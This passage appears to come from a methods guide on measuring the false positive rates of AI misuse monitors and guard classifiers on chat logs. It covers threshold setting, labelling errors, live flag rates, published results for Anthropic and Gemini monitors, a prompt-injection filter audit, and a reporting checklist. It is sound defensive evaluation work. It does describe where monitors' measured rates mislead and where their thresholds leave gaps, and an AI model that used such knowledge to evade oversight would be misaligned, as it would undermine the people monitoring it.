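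These ranges are calculated as if the apparent rate were exact. If the reference is small, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with both ends of the rate's confidence interval. Reading the flags is still much better than relying on this calculation. In the worked example, where the apparent rate was 1.0%, reading them narrowed the estimate to between 0.47% and 0.77%, with borderline requests left out.

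The ranges also assume that the filter did not remove the benign messages that the monitor tends to flag. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much this kind of overlap can change the measured false positive rate. In one of their examples, 30% of 10,000 patients have a disease, the labeller is right 90% of the time and the diagnostic model has a true false positive rate of 20%. By their definition, the measured rate could be from 10.6% to 25.8%, depending on whether the labeller and the model make the same mistakes. (The caption to their figure implies a minimum of 4.8%, but that comes from dividing by the wrong total.) Contamination in chat logs is far lower than in this example, but a guard model and a monitor may make many of the same mistakes.

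### Resetting the threshold after adjudication

In the worked example, the operator had a budget of 1% and the monitor flagged only 0.6% of benign prompts, so the operator can lower the threshold. With borderline requests left out, a 1% budget on 9,960 prompts allows 99 benign flags, 39 more than the current threshold produces.

Readers label the remaining prompts from the highest score down until they have found 39 more benign ones. The operator then sets the new threshold just below the score of the last one. If a tenth of the prompts in this part of the ranking are attacks, the readers will need to label about 43 prompts. Taking the next 39 prompts without reading them would set the threshold slightly too high, because some would be attacks.

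A threshold that fits the budget exactly on one sample will exceed it on new traffic about half the time. If the operator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, the readers should stop at about 83 benign flags in total. The allowance shrinks proportionally more at lower budgets. At a budget of 0.1%, the same reference allows nine benign flags, but only four at 95% confidence. A larger reference reduces this loss.

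The operator then needs new messages to estimate the false positive rate, because the threshold was chosen to make the rate on the old ones equal the budget. Tehabsim and colleagues kept their calibration and evaluation prompts separate and removed any overlap between them. Kramár and colleagues went further by choosing thresholds on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and testing on coding prompts, which more closely resemble requests about cyberattacks.

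Checking the threshold on new messages isn't enough if the same people label both sets, because they can repeat their mistakes. Suppose they mistake a tenth of the flagged benign messages for attacks. While setting the threshold, they count 99 flagged benign messages when there are really 110, so the true rate is 1.10%. On a second set of the same size, they again find about 99 of 110 and report 1.0%. Their mistake made the threshold too low and hid the extra flags on benign messages. Other readers who misjudge only 2% of the flagged benign messages would report 1.08%. A second team could make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both follow the same unclear policy, but it has a chance of finding the problem.

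### Flag rates on live traffic

Live traffic has no labels, so the operator knows only the share of messages that the monitor flags. The formula for f still applies, with this raw flag rate as a. Some of the flagged messages may be attacks, so the true false positive rate f is at most a/(1 − p). If the monitor flags 0.05% of traffic and no more than 1% of messages are attacks, f is at most 0.0505%. In practice, the raw flag rate is a good upper bound.

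The flag rate alone doesn't give a lower bound on the false positive rate. Suppose the monitor flags 0.05% of messages and catches 90% of attacks. If 0.01% of messages are attacks, the false positive rate is 0.041%, but if 0.05% are attacks, it is 0.005%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it scored real queries without affecting the answers. They correctly call this a flag rate or refusal rate in most places, but also describe the system as having low false positive rates. The paper doesn't mention anyone reading the flagged queries, so the 0.05% is an upper bound on the false positive rate. This is still a strong result, because the upper bound is only one query in 2,000.

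They compare it with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported for the first version of the system. That figure is the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It amounts to about 19 conversations, which someone could have read in well under an hour.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. The new design therefore accounts for a fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, and other differences explain most of the apparent drop from 0.38%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but people attacking them found more serious weaknesses.

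Kramár and colleagues give no flag rate for the probes deployed in Gemini. They measured false positive rates on test prompts that include the user traffic they count as benign. On 33,132 short test prompts, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7%, or about 230. Another probe, designed by an automated search, flagged 0.1%, or about 33.

Hidden attacks would affect the second figure far more than the first. If one test prompt in 1,000 asked for help with a cyberattack, a probe that caught 90% of these prompts would flag about 30 of them. Those 30 would make up about an eighth of the first probe's flags but nearly all of the second's. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their classifiers' poor results, but they don't describe reading the flagged traffic. Reading the second probe's 33 flagged prompts would take about 17 minutes at 30 seconds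 each.

They also show how much the result depends on what an operator wants from the threshold. They first gave missed attacks a lower weight, then raised it because the thresholds let too many attacks through. The change increased the share of ordinary short prompts that the selected probe flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%, and reduced the share of short attacks it missed from 16.7% to 8.6%.

### Whether a referral counts as a flag

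The audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş shows how much a false positive rate can change while the monitor and the labels stay the same. Their filter can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. They ran it on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign requests, with and without a language model that reviews doubtful cases.

| Model review | What counts as a flag | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
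| No | Referrals and denials | 11.70% | 94.77% |
| No | Denials only | 1.51% | 0.80% |
| Yes | Referrals and denials | 11.70% | 94.77% |
| Yes | Denials only | 4.73% | 42.28% |

Without the model review, the filter flagged 178 benign requests (11.70%) but denied only 23 (1.51%). Both rates are correct, but each belongs with the recall in its own row. Combining the 1.51% with the 94.77% recall would misrepresent the filter, which at 1.51% denies almost no attacks and sends 68.5% of all requests to a person.

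That workload would be lower on ordinary traffic, because most requests in the test were malicious. The filter referred 155 of the 1,521 benign requests, about 10%. At that rate, on a service with a million benign requests a day, people would still have to read about 100,000 of them.

Adding the model review turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 49 of them for benign requests. The results don't show this change when referrals and denials both count as flags. For a user, waiting for a person to review a request is different from being refused, so a report should give the number of requests with each outcome.

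The 23 denials of benign requests also show why someone should look at the flags. All of them came from a component meant to inspect replies, which the system had mistakenly run on the start of each request. The component usually reacted to words such as "password". For example, it denied a question about resetting a forgotten password. The 1.51% therefore measures this fault and is little evidence of how well the filter recognises prompt injections.

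### What a report should state

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned their findings into a ten-item checklist for prompt-injection defences. Other omissions matter for chat logs. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses labels from a model judge and excludes unlabelled pieces of text from the evaluation. If a judge tends to leave difficult pieces unlabelled, the measured false positive rate will be too low, so readers need to know how many pieces were excluded.

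A report of a false positive rate measured on chat logs should state:

- which outcomes count as a flag, and whether the rate is per message or per conversation
- the name and version of the log, the filters and deduplication applied to it, and the number of messages left out at each step
- the policy that defines an attack, and how the evaluator treated borderline requests
- the number of messages and flags, how many flags people read, and how many of those were attacks, borderline or benign
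- who read the flags, whether they could see the monitor's score, and any measured error rates
- the raw rate and the corrected rate, with an interval that allows for near-copies
- the threshold actually in use, and whether different messages and readers served to set it and to estimate the rate
- recall at the same threshold, preferably for each kind of attack
- for live traffic, the raw flag rate under that name, unless someone has read the flags
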